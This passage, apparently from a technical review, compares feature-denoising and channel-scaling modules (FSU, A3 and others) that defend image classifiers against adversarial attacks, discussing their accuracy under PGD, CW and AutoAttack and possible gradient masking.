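For an image with mean μ and standard deviation σ in some channel, FSU draws two random numbers, e₁ and e₂, from a standard normal distribution and computes

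μ′ = μ + α e₁ S_μ and σ′ = σ + β e₂ S_σ

S_μ and S_σ measure how much the two statistics vary among the images in the batch, and α and β set the strength of the noise. The module then shifts and rescales the feature map to the new mean and standard deviation. Suppose μ = 3, σ = 1, S_μ = 0.5 and S_σ = 0.2, with α = β = 1. If the draws are e₁ = 1 and e₂ = −1, the new mean is 3.5 and the new standard deviation is 0.8. An activation of 5, two standard deviations above the old mean, becomes 3.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.1.

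FSU restores the spread between images but not the value each image had before the attack. Wang and colleagues calculate that its average output equals its input, so on average it passes on the attacked features unchanged.

The largest gains came against a version of the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack that searches for the smallest total change to an image that causes a mistake. For one adversarially trained network, accuracy rose from 0.5% to 83.7%. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of network scored 59.0% under this attack, slightly above its clean accuracy of 58.8%. Wang and colleagues said that accuracy above the clean level warrants investigation.

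This is probably because the attack stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. The altered image then lies just past the decision boundary, and a new random draw can easily move it back. An attacker who pushed the image slightly further would not have this problem.

FSU gave almost no benefit under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained network with FSU for 20 epochs, trying 15 combinations of α and β. Accuracy under PGD-100 rose in all 15, by up to 1.3 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.8% before fine-tuning and ranged from 45.4% to 47.1% afterward, rising in eight combinations and falling in seven. The table includes no network fine-tuned for the same time without FSU, so even these small gains might come from the extra training.

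Wang and colleagues acknowledged the limitation and attributed it to targeted attacks, since a channel's mean and standard deviation don't record the direction in which an attack moves the features. The randomness is another possible cause. The main experiments don't include an attack that averages gradients over many random draws, the method that had exposed the weakness of stochastic activation pruning. They also used only small images, from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two digit datasets.

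### Amplification and attenuation

Activation amplification and attenuation (A3) is a module that scales whole channels, as CAS and CIFS do. During training, it also produces a deliberately worse version of the features for comparison. Gonçalves and colleagues, who proposed A3, normally insert it once, after the network's last group of residual blocks.

A3 averages each channel over all positions and multiplies the averages by a learned matrix to get one score per channel. Gumbel-softmax turns each score into a mask value m close to 0 or 1. The module then adds up the absolute activations in all channels (s₁) and in the selected channels alone (s₂), and computes

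f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

A3 multiplies a channel by 1 minus its scale to attenuate it, and by 1 plus its scale to amplify it. The scale is f for selected channels and 1 − f for the others. If s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 100, then f = 0.67. Attenuation then leaves the selected channels with 33% of their activity and the others with 67%, while amplification raises the selected channels to 167% and the others to 133%.

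Two additional losses use both the attenuated and the amplified features. The first penalizes the network if the attenuated features of an attacked image give a larger classification error than the amplified features. The second pulls together the logits computed from the attenuated features of a clean image and its attacked version, and pushes them away from the logits computed from the amplified features. At test time, the network uses only the attenuated features.

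The gain depends heavily on the attack. For the last two columns, Gonçalves and colleagues switched the trained module off at test time.

| Attack | Plain adversarial training | With A3 | Gain (points) | A3 switched off at test time | Gain that remains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 49.1% | 58.7% | 9.5 | 51.6% | 2.4 |
| PGD-100 | 47.5% | 57.0% | 9.5 | 48.9% | 1.4 |
| CW, PGD version | 48.2% | 52.3% | 4.1 | 51.6% | 3.4 |
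| AutoAttack | 44.3% | 47.3% | 3.0 | 46.7% | 2.4 |

Scaling the channels at test time added 7.1 points under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the gain under AutoAttack therefore comes from training with the module and its losses, and remains in the other layers without the filter. Even the amplified features, which are meant to make the network worse, scored 45.9% under AutoAttack, 1.6 points above plain adversarial training.

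The gap between the attacks also suggests that the active module makes PGD less effective without removing many adversarial examples. Replacing Gumbel-softmax with a hard threshold lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 58.7% to 52.2%, but accuracy under AutoAttack only from 47.3% to 46.8%. Gonçalves and colleagues attributed the difference to the smooth mask making training easier. If that were the whole explanation, accuracy under AutoAttack should have fallen more too.

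A3's evaluation included several standard checks for gradient masking. Accuracy fell with more PGD steps and with larger perturbations, and the gradient-free Square attack was weaker than the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack. These results are evidence against severe masking like that in k-winners-take-all. They don't rule out partial masking, because none of the attacks was adapted to the module. An adapted attack could compute gradients with A3 switched off and test the resulting images with it on.

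### Seven modules under one training recipe

Gonçalves and colleagues used the official code and recommended settings of the earlier modules for their comparison. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, when each module is added to a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with small images and 200 classes.

| Module | PGD-20, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, Tiny ImageNet |
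|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS (2021) | +0.9 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| CIFS (2021) | +2.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| FSR (2023) | +2.3 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| FPCM (2023) | +0.8 | +1.9 | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| EMFF (2025) | +1.9 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +1.0 |
| FTA2C (2026) | +2.9 | +1.1 | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| A3 (2026) | +9.5 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +1.8 |

EMFF estimates feature uncertainty in several layers and uses the estimates to refine the features. FTA2C extends FSR by also aligning the features of clean and attacked images.

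All seven modules helped against PGD-20, but CAS and CIFS lowered accuracy under AutoAttack on all three datasets. FPCM was the only one whose gain on CIFAR-10 was larger under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, which is consistent with its being a linear filter that doesn't obstruct gradients. Its gain of 1.9 points is close to the 1.8 that Bu and colleagues had reported. In a WideResNet-34-10, however, FPCM lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.8 points.

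The number of added weights doesn't explain the ranking. FTA2C nearly doubles the size of the ResNet-18, from 11.2 million weights to 21.9 million, while A3 adds only 0.3 million. RiFT, which fine-tunes the network's existing weights without adding a filter, gained 1.9 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the same as FPCM and more than every other module except A3.

The comparison somewhat favors A3, because Gonçalves and colleagues tuned its settings on CIFAR-10 and used the published settings for the others. They cite the 2018 denoising block but don't include it, and Bai and colleagues and Yan and colleagues also leave it out of their comparisons. Training a ResNet-18 with the block under this recipe would take little compute and would show where it ranks among its successors on small images.
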